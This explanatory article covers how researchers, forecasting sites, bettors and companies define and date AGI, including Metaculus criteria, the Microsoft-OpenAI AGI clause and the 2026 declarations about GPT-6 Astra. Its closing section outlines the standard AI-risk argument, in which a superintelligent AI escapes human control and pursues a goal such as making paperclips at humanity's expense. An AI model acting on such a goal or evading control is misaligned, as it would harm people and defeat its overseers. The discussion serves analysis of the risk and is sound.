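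### What researchers mean by "intelligence"

Timeline surveys give respondents a definition, but Bertram Højer and three colleagues in Copenhagen asked researchers for their own. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, they collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025 from people in language technology, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields. Respondents chose which of ten criteria mattered to their own notion of intelligence and which current language models lacked. The table lists six of the ten criteria.

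| Criterion | Matters for intelligence | Lacking in current models |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | 74% | 32% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

About 71% of respondents said that current language models aren't intelligent. The three most popular criteria for intelligence were also among those that respondents most often said the models lacked. This pattern could result from the AI effect, if people favour whatever machines still can't do, or from accurate judgement, if machines really lack the core of intelligence. A survey at one date isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, although the emphasis on coping with novelty goes back at least to the definitions that Legg and Hutter collected in 2007.

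Højer and colleagues found no significant differences between career stages in the choice of criteria for intelligence, apart from a few effects on the less popular criteria. But about 56% of students thought current models were intelligent, while 77% of senior researchers disagreed. The two groups may have meant different things by "reasoning", which the survey explained in only one line, or they may have agreed on its meaning but disagreed about what the models can do.

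Researchers may have become more willing to credit machines with understanding. In the 2022 survey that Mitchell and Krakauer cited, language researchers split almost evenly on whether a text-only model could understand language. In the newer survey, only about a third said that current systems lack understanding. The questions differ, however, since the first was about what is possible in principle and the second was about existing products.

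A March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) appears more sceptical. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% of the 475 researchers called it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI. They were judging a method, so a researcher who expected AGI in five years through some new technique could give the same answer. Their view is also hard to disprove, because companies keep adding new training methods and a sceptic can always say that the latest one wasn't among the "current approaches" of early 2025.

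### Disagreement that remains

A shared definition would clear up some of this confusion, but it wouldn't resolve most of the disagreement about dates. RAND's review, which language models drafted under the direction of human researchers, concludes that ambiguous definitions cause only part of that disagreement. People who have similar training, work in the same organisation and use the same data often reach very different conclusions.

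In the 2023 survey, respondents who read the same definition of HLMI also disagreed widely about when it would arrive. The middle 70% of their estimates of the chance that it would arrive within 20 years ran from 4% to 75%. Many of them didn't realise how far apart they were. Of 671 researchers who compared their own view of the timing with that of a typical AI researcher, 44% thought they disagreed "not much" and only 10% "a lot".

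RAND also notes that forecasts have moved earlier under every definition, including those on Metaculus. So the direction of the change is much better established than its size or any particular forecast date.

### Whether the respondents changed their definitions

AI Impacts kept its wording, so a rewritten question can't explain the 13-year shift. But it surveys a new sample each time and doesn't ask respondents how they interpret the words. A researcher might decide in 2022 that AI can write a good report, then decide in 2023 that writing one properly includes checking every source. The definition of HLMI would be the same, but the researcher would expect more of an AI that meets it.

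Surveying the same people over time would help. The survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) contacted the 2016 respondents again in 2019. However, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the 2019 survey reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI, so respondents were no longer forecasting the same target.

The Forecasting Research Institute twice asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters, nine months apart, how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale that compares it with past technologies. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

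The institute asked panelists to predict when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The written criteria will stay the same, but the panelists will decide whether a system meets them. If they read "outperform" more strictly as systems improve, they will take longer to agree that AGI exists.

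## Forecasts and bets with criteria fixed in advance

A panel that votes on whether AGI exists can interpret its criteria a little more strictly each year. Forecasters can prevent some of this by writing down specific tasks, scores and time limits in advance. These written conditions are called the forecasting question's resolution criteria.

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, uses questions with criteria fixed in advance. Anyone can forecast how likely an event is to happen by each date, and can revise the forecast later. The site combines the forecasts into a community median that gives more weight to recent ones. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains that the site also scores people on their accuracy, which gives them a reason to update their forecasts. When something seems to meet the criteria, the site's staff check it against the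 question's text and, if they agree, record the date. If the facts or the wording don't allow an answer, they resolve the question as "ambiguous" and nobody gets a score.

### Four feats for one system

The physicist and Metaculus co-founder Anthony Aguirre (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, listed four things that a single system would have to do:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal, which was for text-only conversation;
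- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as WinoGrande;
- match a 75th-percentile student on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test, working from images of the pages and having seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone, and explore all 24 rooms, in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

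Aguirre chose four tasks that a typical college-educated person could do easily. A single unified system had to do all of them, so a combination of four specialist programs wouldn't count. The system should be able to explain its answer to an SAT question, for example, or describe its progress in the game. A commenter in the forum thread *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would* defended this design, arguing that any one system able to do four such different things would be general enough to do many others.

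Machines had met the Winograd condition by 2021. They have also met the SAT condition if only the score matters. GPT-4 scored 700 on the mathematics section in 2023, above the 75th percentile of 600 in 2016. But developers train their models on web text, which includes many SAT papers, and they don't publish a list of what they used. If the training data matters too, no leading model qualifies, and none will until someone trains one without SAT papers, which no company has an obvious reason to do.

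Montezuma's Revenge is hard for programs that learn by trial and error, because the player has to climb, jump and dodge for a long time before earning any points. In 2018 a program from OpenAI usually found 22 of the 24 rooms, but it needed roughly two billion frames of play, about a year at normal speed. The question allows 100 hours, or about 22 million frames.

Today's models learn games much faster. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps spread over months, and a month later Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. Tom's Hardware reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* that the model finished the puzzle game for $571 of computing. These are different games, so the results don't formally settle anything, but it would be surprising if such models couldn't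 explore 24 rooms.

That leaves the Turing test. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a LessWrong post, called it the hardest of the four because only it has an opponent, who can keep looking for new weaknesses. The models that passed Jones and Bergen's test faced students and paid volunteers for at most fifteen minutes. A judge can also ask a chatbot for something its developer forbids, such as a recipe for a chemical weapon, and recognise the machine by its stock refusal, since a person would probably refuse in different words.

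### A date that stayed two years away

In early 2020 the Metaculus community median was around 2050. Roughly a year before The Decoder's article it was October 2042, and by the time of the article it was January 2026. It had moved to 18 October 2025 by the time the play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened on Manifold. Nobody had met the criteria by that date. The table shows later medians for this question and for a stricter "general AI" question.

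| Seen | Weakly general AI | Wait | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 24 months | |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 22 months | |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 months | |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months | June 2033 |
| Spring 2026 | April 2028 | 24 months | September 2032 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 months | February 2033 |
| Late July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 13 months | November 2030 |

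Between December 2024 and June 2026, the crowd's forecast date moved eighteen months later, even though models improved greatly. Much of that shift is arithmetic, because the earliest dates drop out of the forecast as they pass without the event. The crowd may also have lost confidence or tacitly raised its standard.

Metaculus' December 2024 forecast gave a 25% chance that the question would resolve by 10 September 2025, which it didn't. With no other new information, the updated median would be the date by which the old forecast had reached 62.5%, halfway between 25% and 100%. The old forecast reached 50% in December 2026 and 75% in October 2029, so the new median would be around early 2028. The actual Metaculus median was April 2027 in August 2025 and October 2027 at the end of October 2025. Forecasters had therefore become somewhat more optimistic than the passing of time alone would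 have made them, even though the median date was later than in the December 2024 forecast.

A forecast date can also move later because someone has to run the tests. Suppose capable systems already exist and there is a 3% chance each month that somebody arranges and publishes a qualifying demonstration. The chance that nobody has done so after 24 months is 0.97^24, or about 48%. The median wait is therefore about two years, and after another year without a demonstration, the median remaining wait is still about two years. Traders on the Manifold market worried about this and asked what would happen if nobody ran a Loebner-type test.

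Between 20 June and late July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI moved almost ten months earlier, and the median for general AI moved 27 months earlier. In June, the middle half of forecasts for weakly general AI ran from November 2026 to March 2032. Five weeks later, it ended in November 2029. Both questions include a Turing test, so a change in expectations about that test could have moved both dates. But the general AI question also requires a skilled robot, and its date moved more. Some people were probably forecasting their own idea of AGI instead of the listed conditions, and moved both dates when they became more impressed with AI in general.

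Both questions were still open in late July.

### The least interesting part sets the date

A question that requires every part waits for the slowest one. Suppose the chances that someone will have demonstrated each part by a certain year are 95% for the Winograd score, 95% for the SAT, 90% for the Turing test and 60% for the Atari game. If the parts are independent, the chance of all four is

$$0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.60 \approx 0.49.$$

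The median forecast is therefore a little after that year. Making the first three parts certain would raise the chance only to 60%, while making the game certain instead would raise it to 81%. Forecasters following this question should spend most of their time on whether anyone will bother with a video game from 1984, though that may reveal little about when general AI will arrive.

The parts aren't independent, since a system that learns games quickly is probably good at conversation too. If the system failed the other parts only when it also failed the game, the chance of passing all four would be 60%. If it never failed more than one part, the chance would be 40%. In both cases, the game lowers the chance the most.

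Nobody knows what is delaying resolution of the weak Metaculus question. One trader on the Manifold market bet against it because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. But Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) covers learning the game in under 30 minutes, and in November 2025 its median, from only 62 forecasters, was April 2026, a year and a half before the median for the weak question. If they were right, the game accounted for little of the delay, which came mainly from the Turing test, the clause about SAT papers, or the lack of anyone willing to organise a test.

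### The stricter question, and a contest that disappeared

Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces the criteria for general AI. A system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send text, images and audio, and are told to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine. Given suitable robot hardware, it must be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from instructions. It must also average at least 90% on a large set of multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects, and score similarly on interview-level programming problems. Each task must be one that at least some people can do, which is a higher bar than what a typical graduate can do.

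The question-answering and programming parts are the kind of task language models do well, so the date depends mainly on the Turing test and the model car. The medians for the two questions were twelve years apart in October 2022 (2028 and 2040) and about three years apart by July 2026.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, asked a similar question. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. According to Hadshar, the tournament defined "advanced AI" by a two-hour adversarial Turing test, expert questions, programming problems and Montezuma's Revenge, with no robot requirement. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046, while Metaculus users' was 2040 for the version with a robot. Fixed criteria made clear what each group was forecasting, but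 their medians still spanned 20 years.

The tournament also used a very different criterion, asking when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030 and about 21% by 2050. In an unpaid survey afterwards, superforecasters gave a 13% chance that AGI would exist by 2070, defined as cheap systems that can fully replace human labour, or that change the world as much as such systems would. Different numbers of people answered the two questions, but superforecasters seem to have expected Bostrom to affirm that AGI exists well before such systems were built.

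A criterion can also refer to something that stops existing. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) asked when the contest would give its medal for a program that passes the Turing test. The question opened in September 2021, but the last contest had been in 2019. Five people made forecasts, with a median of July 2031, and in March 2025 Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous. The weakly general AI question avoids this problem only because its criterion is a test "of the type" that would win the medal, so the staff must decide which tests qualify.

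### Olympiad gold

The clearest result so far is for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary school students. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. The superforecasters' median date for reaching that standard was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

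The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had bet on the same event in late 2021. Yudkowsky expected AI to advance in sudden leaps and Christiano expected smoother progress, so they looked for a near-term event to which they gave different odds. Christiano gave gold by 2025 an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. They staked credit for being right, not money. After the gold, someone who had trusted the two men equally should have trusted Yudkowsky's forecasts about twice as much as Christiano's. Without a gold, they should have favoured Christiano's forecasts by only 92 to 84.

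Christiano had first offered 4% on an AI solving the contest's hardest problem, then settled on 8% for gold. Under his first offer, the 2025 contest would have counted in his favour, because Gemini's 35 points came from five complete solutions and it missed the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* paid out if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, which avoided arguments over such details.

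Forecasters sometimes expect too much. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, many people forecast scores near 90% for the end of 2025. Epoch AI notes that the best scores were around 80%, although the models it had tested collectively solved 87% of the problems. Public predictions by prominent people do worse. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the eleven it tracks, and only the one about olympiad gold had come true. The misses included a forecast that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. But the site picks the most publicized predictions, which are rarely the most careful.

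A deadline can also make a forecast look worse than it was. Aidan McLau forecast that one of OpenAI's o-series models would probably solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks this as false. AI helped to prove one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The verdict is correct because the forecast missed its deadline, but someone who had believed it would have been better prepared for 2026 than someone who had dismissed it.

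### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, set out a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage on ten tasks, most of which Marcus had proposed in earlier essays. Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, thought that AI would manage at least eight by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if it does, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it doesn't. At those stakes, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. Early in 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put Brundage's chances at 17%.

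They describe four of the tasks as ones for ordinary adults, two as ones for experts and four as testing the limits of the most proficient people:

- Ordinary adults: follow an unseen film; follow a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- Experts: write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert.
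- The most proficient: write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries; translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage needs eight of the ten tasks, including at least two of the hardest four. Mathematics looks like his best route to those two. In September 2026, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* reported that OpenAI had disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, an internal model produced the proof, and GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it. If judges accepted both the discovery task and the proof task on evidence like this, but neither of the writing tasks, Brundage would still need all six of the others. If he had an independent 95% chance on each, he would get all six about 74%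 of the time. The words "reliably" and "bug-free" in the criteria make it easy for a judge to find a failure.

The bet deals with some of the problems that have held up the Metaculus questions. A task counts if it was feasible by the deadline at a modest cost, say a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has done it. The two men left out physical tasks so that the bet wouldn't depend on robots. They allow some tailoring to each task but don't want ten completely separate systems. But the bet gives a panel of judges broad discretion, and whether a book is of Pulitzer quality is far more open to argument than a test score.

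The criteria have also changed slightly since the bet began. After the mathematician Daniel Litt objected to the proof task, the two men narrowed it to papers that rely on results already in formal libraries, or close to them, and defined success as 20 out of 20. The change made the task easier, which favours Brundage, but they published it beside the original so that anyone can judge its effect. Marcus has kept to the list. He forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and in September 2026 he cited the same tasks when rejecting a claim that AGI had arrived. This is good evidence that he has not moved the goalposts, at least on this point.

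### The Turing test by 2029

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil $20,000, to go to charity, that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. They wrote their own version of the test. Three judges each interview four candidates, three people and a computer, for two hours apiece. The computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

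The ranking rule is more demanding than it sounds, because a machine that nobody could tell from a person would finish in the top two of four only half the time, or a little more often if ties help it. A machine that deserved to pass could therefore fail in a single sitting, and Kurzweil's side might need several attempts. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* reports that Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an AI passing at about 88%. The results of the longest published experiment, the Finnish games of up to 100 minutes, were consistent with that optimism, though the judges weren't experts chosen to catch a machine.

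### What happens to a target that can't move

The meaning of Aguirre's list didn't change between 2020 and 2026, so a rewritten definition can't explain the changes in the median. But the list also reflects what people in 2020 thought would be hard. In late July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected superintelligent AI about 28 months after the first weakly general system. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before their median date for general AI. Medians don't strictly add, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question. Still, superintelligence coming first makes some sense if the general AI question can't resolve until a robot can handle small car parts.

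In the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, the author will judge whether a system that has met Metaculus's general AI criteria deserves to be called AGI. The author worried that a rigid model, unable to develop new abilities on its own, might meet them. In April 2026 the market gave a 76% chance that the system would not deserve the name, though only a handful of people had traded. If they are right, the Metaculus question will resolve on a definite date, but people will still argue about whether AGI exists.

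A question depends less on any one criterion if only some of its criteria have to be met. In 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet on slower AI progress. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* reprints the terms, under which they would win if no more than one event on a list happened by the end of 2025. The list included scores on mathematics and programming benchmarks, olympiad gold, and a robot that could wash dishes and put them away without breaking any. They could lose even if no robot managed this, because any two of the other events were enough.

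Requiring any three of the four feats in Aguirre's question, instead of all four, would raise the chance in the worked example from 49% to 92%. But a system could then qualify without passing the Turing test, the feat many people would care about most.

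## Declarations of AGI and the contracts that depended on them

For several years, Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology that would end when AGI arrived, so the companies needed a way to decide when that had happened. Billions of dollars depended on the answer. They started with a one-sentence definition, then reportedly added a financial threshold, then appointed a panel of experts to decide. In April 2026 they announced terms that don't mention AGI.

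### A sentence in a charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The definition describes the company's goal clearly enough, but it is hard to apply. "Most" could refer to kinds of task, hours worked or wages paid, and Müller and Bostrom's survey had the same problem with "most professions." A machine that beat people at every desk job but no manual one might meet the definition if work is measured by wages but not if it is measured by hours. The definition also leaves out cost, so it doesn't settle whether a system counts if it outperforms an accountant but costs ten times as much.

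Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and that year's contract became public during the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the definition in the 36-page agreement, which is almost word for word the charter's. "The board determines when we've attained AGI," OpenAI's website read, as quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*, and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a decision that its own board would make.

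Microsoft may have accepted this because AGI seemed remote. Geoffrey Irving's point about vague targets also applies to contracts. Leaving the wording vague had little consequence in 2019, but by the time the wording mattered, each side favoured its own interpretation.

### A hundred billion dollars

In December 2024 The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had set a financial condition for AGI. The companies would treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion in total, according to the passage quoted in Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the older test, so a system would have to outperform people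 at most commercially valuable work and also be able to earn that much.

People made fun of this, but it does solve a real problem. Two companies in a dispute need a condition that accountants can check, and profit is much easier to check than "most economically valuable work". (The reported wording asks only for the *ability* to generate the profit, which lets some of the argument back in.)

Profit is a poor measure of intelligence because it depends on prices, running costs and competition. If five companies sold systems that could do most jobs, they might undercut one another until none made much money. A search engine can earn $100 billion without being generally intelligent.

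The condition also favoured Microsoft, as Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* argued at the time. OpenAI was on course for about $4 billion in revenue in 2024 and had never made a profit. Even if all of that revenue had been profit, reaching $100 billion at the same rate would have taken 25 years. OpenAI's charter kept its 2018 wording, so the standard the company had agreed with its main investor was much higher than its public one.

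### From a panel to fixed dates

During their 2025 renegotiation, the companies also disagreed about whether AGI was close. OODA Loop summarises a report that Altman and other OpenAI executives thought they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. Each man's estimate of progress suited his company's position in the contract. Microsoft wanted the clause removed and, according to Fortune (2025), worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

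In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could still declare AGI, but that an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. They dropped the panel's role six months later. The table compares the terms OpenAI (2025) announced in October with those Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
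| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a cap on the total |

The October terms had already made a declaration of AGI matter less, since Microsoft would keep its licence even to models built after AGI. But the panel's verdict still determined when the revenue share ended. If that share was still the 20% reported in Thurrott's article, Microsoft would receive $2 billion of every $10 billion OpenAI took in before a verdict, so OpenAI had a reason to want an early verdict and Microsoft a late one.

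The companies did not announce how they would choose the experts or what definition the experts would use. In a joint statement that February, published by OpenAI (2026), they said that the contractual definition of AGI remained the same, again without giving it. Readers had to guess, and some assumed a lower bar than OpenAI's public definition. Fortune's article, for example, described that definition as doing most valuable *cognitive* tasks at least as well as a human, which leaves out manual work and requires only matching human performance.

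The April announcement says that the payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Fixed dates such as 2030 are a sensible replacement because their arrival can't be disputed. In the same month, OpenAI published new principles that give AGI less weight than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

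### "I do think we're there"

On 3 September 2026, a little over four months after the clause disappeared, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). According to Information Age, he thought people might look back on "about this time", and perhaps this model, as the moment when AGI was created. The AGI Society quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." But he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (quoted in M.G. Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*) and left others to decide whether Astra qualified.

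In 2019 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever defined AGI in *The OpenAI Mission* in almost the same words as the charter. Brockman didn't try to show in September that Astra meets this definition, and reporters used different ones. Franzen compared the claim with the charter's definition. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) used another of OpenAI's phrases, systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy.

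Brockman came closest to giving a criterion for AGI in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. When the interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after its training, Brockman answered that what matters is that a system can learn from its user and adapt, either by changing itself or by writing notes. He said that OpenAI had expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all." He seems to have stopped using the 2019 definition rather than quietly lowered it, but a customer who remembers that definition will think he claimed more than he did.

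Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that Astra trained on, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived." He promised 400,000 more chips in the same post, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

It was Huang's second announcement of the year. In March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had already achieved AGI. According to Fortune (2026), Fridman had offered him an unusual test: whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. TechSpot reports that Huang thought an AI could run such a company, though not Nvidia. He has also called the milestone senseless on an earnings call, and has said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. Intelligence limited to certain tasks isn't general, so he can't have been using the term in any sense that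 researchers have proposed.

Days before OpenAI launched Astra, Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to AInauten's *OpenAI hails 'new era of artificial general intelligence' with Astra model release*. OpenAI's president then used the term to market the model.

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours, objecting that he had given "no evidence and no definitions" and calling the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat." *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a blog post from the consultancy Forrester, agreed that Huang's claim sounded like marketing but accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. It said Marcus had helped write the 2025 definition that compares AI with a well-educated adult, then switched to the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, some of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

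Marcus and Brundage published the ten tasks in December 2024, before the 2025 definition and long before Astra, so the order of events favours Marcus. But the accusation has some merit. Most well-educated adults will never write a Pulitzer-quality book or make a Nobel-quality discovery, so Marcus has endorsed two standards of quite different difficulty. A system could meet one and fail the other, and he would have to say which one he means by AGI.

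### One model against seventy years of tests

On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and a journal on the subject, published a comparison of Astra's results with the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. It used those tests because neither Brockman nor Huang had named one.

The tests have little in common. The list includes Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to originate something that its designers can't explain by its design. Selmer Bringsjord, one of the Lovelace Test's three inventors, had wanted to replace chess with a test of creativity. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. AI researcher Nils Nilsson's test, the closest of these to OpenAI's charter, requires machines to do the jobs that people do for pay.

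Among the newer benchmarks, Astra had nearly saturated ARC-AGI-3 on one setup in ARC Prize's tests, though ARC Prize had warned that saturating it wouldn't prove AGI. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages don't show whether Astra beats human workers at most jobs, because they measure the share of tasks completed and don't compare Astra with people who do those tasks for a living.

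For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. That evidence doesn't necessarily apply to a newer model, which might be much cleverer and also easier to spot as a machine. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, GPT-4.5 passed only when given a persona, so the result depends heavily on how a model talks.

The Lovelace Test may now be far too easy if read literally, because engineers can't fully account for most of what large language models produce. When the test was published in 2001, a designer could usually trace a program's output back to rules that somebody had written.

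Nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed. The coffee test, for example, needs a robot, so a model can't take it alone.

The Society was also careful about what to credit to Astra. According to OpenAI, the proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that it disclosed days after the launch came from a more capable internal model, and Astra only formalised and checked it. This matters because "general" describes the range of a single system. If five systems each pass a different two of ten tests, they have passed all ten between them, but none has passed more than two.

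OpenAI could fairly reply that Brockman was describing an era, and evidence from several systems is relevant to that claim. The internal model can probably do most of what Astra does, but Astra may not be able to do what the internal model did. If either should be called AGI, the internal model has the stronger case, but outsiders can't test it.

### Who gains from which bar

Huang sells the chips that companies buy to build AGI, so he benefits from a low bar for declaring it, particularly in a post that promises more chips. While the clause existed, a declaration could have released OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft, but it would also have started a fight with the investor that supplied much of its money and computing. After April 2026, a declaration had no effect on the contract and was good publicity. The timing of Brockman's remarks fits this change in incentives, but it also fits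 the simpler explanation that Astra was much better than anything OpenAI had in April.

Critics have interests too. Marcus has argued for years that language models fall short, and his reputation would suffer if one turned out to be generally intelligent. The AGI Society represents researchers who used the term before the big companies did. These interests don't make the critics' arguments wrong, and anyone can check whether Huang gave a definition.

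An unsupported claim is weaker evidence when the speaker benefits from making it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is AGI by some fixed definition. They expect the company's executives to call it AGI 80% of the time if it is and 60% of the time if it isn't, because the label helps sales either way. When the executives do call it AGI, the probability rises only to about 36%. Huang's declaration seems to have had similarly little effect on investors, who didn't care, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. A statement against the speaker's interests deserves more weight. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, which seems unlikely to help OpenAI's sales.

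The declarations are much better evidence of how people use the term AGI than of what the systems can do. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a Scientific American article from that September, George Musser writes that the field used to redraw the line between human and machine intelligence after each advance so that machines still fell short, and that the leading companies are now trying to erase it. He also found that the people who have used the term longest disagree about where the line was. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AI became general when it acquired language, as he said in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig. He complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence or consciousness.

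Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term, told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The lack of a creative spark may be a fair objection. But objecting that Astra does only what Goertzel could do demands more than human ability, and is closer to praise coming from a professional AI researcher. A system that could do everything Goertzel can would easily exceed the level of a typical skilled adult, which is the threshold Google DeepMind's researchers set for "Competent AGI".

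The term AGI still has one formal use at OpenAI. In its charter, the company promises that if a safety-conscious project with good values comes close to building AGI "before we do", it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." If Astra is nearly AGI, OpenAI's strongest rivals are probably within two years of it too, and the promise might then apply to one of them. If Astra already is AGI, no rival can get there first, and on a literal reading the promise no longer applies.

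## Definitions of intelligence in arguments about AI risk

OpenAI promised to help a rival that got close to AGI because it worried that companies racing to build it would neglect safety. Most arguments that AI could be catastrophic also start from machines reaching some level of intelligence, so people who disagree about the word can end up disagreeing about the danger. The best-known argument has three steps:

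1. AI could become far more intelligent than people, who would then lose control of it.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake.
3. So a superintelligent AI could have a goal that conflicts with human survival, and it would be very good at achieving that goal.

The usual reason for step 1 comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Nick Bostrom named step 2 the orthogonality thesis because it treats intelligence and goals as independent, like the axes of a graph. The stock example of step 3 is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns the whole world, including the people, into paperclips.

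### General and instrumental intelligence

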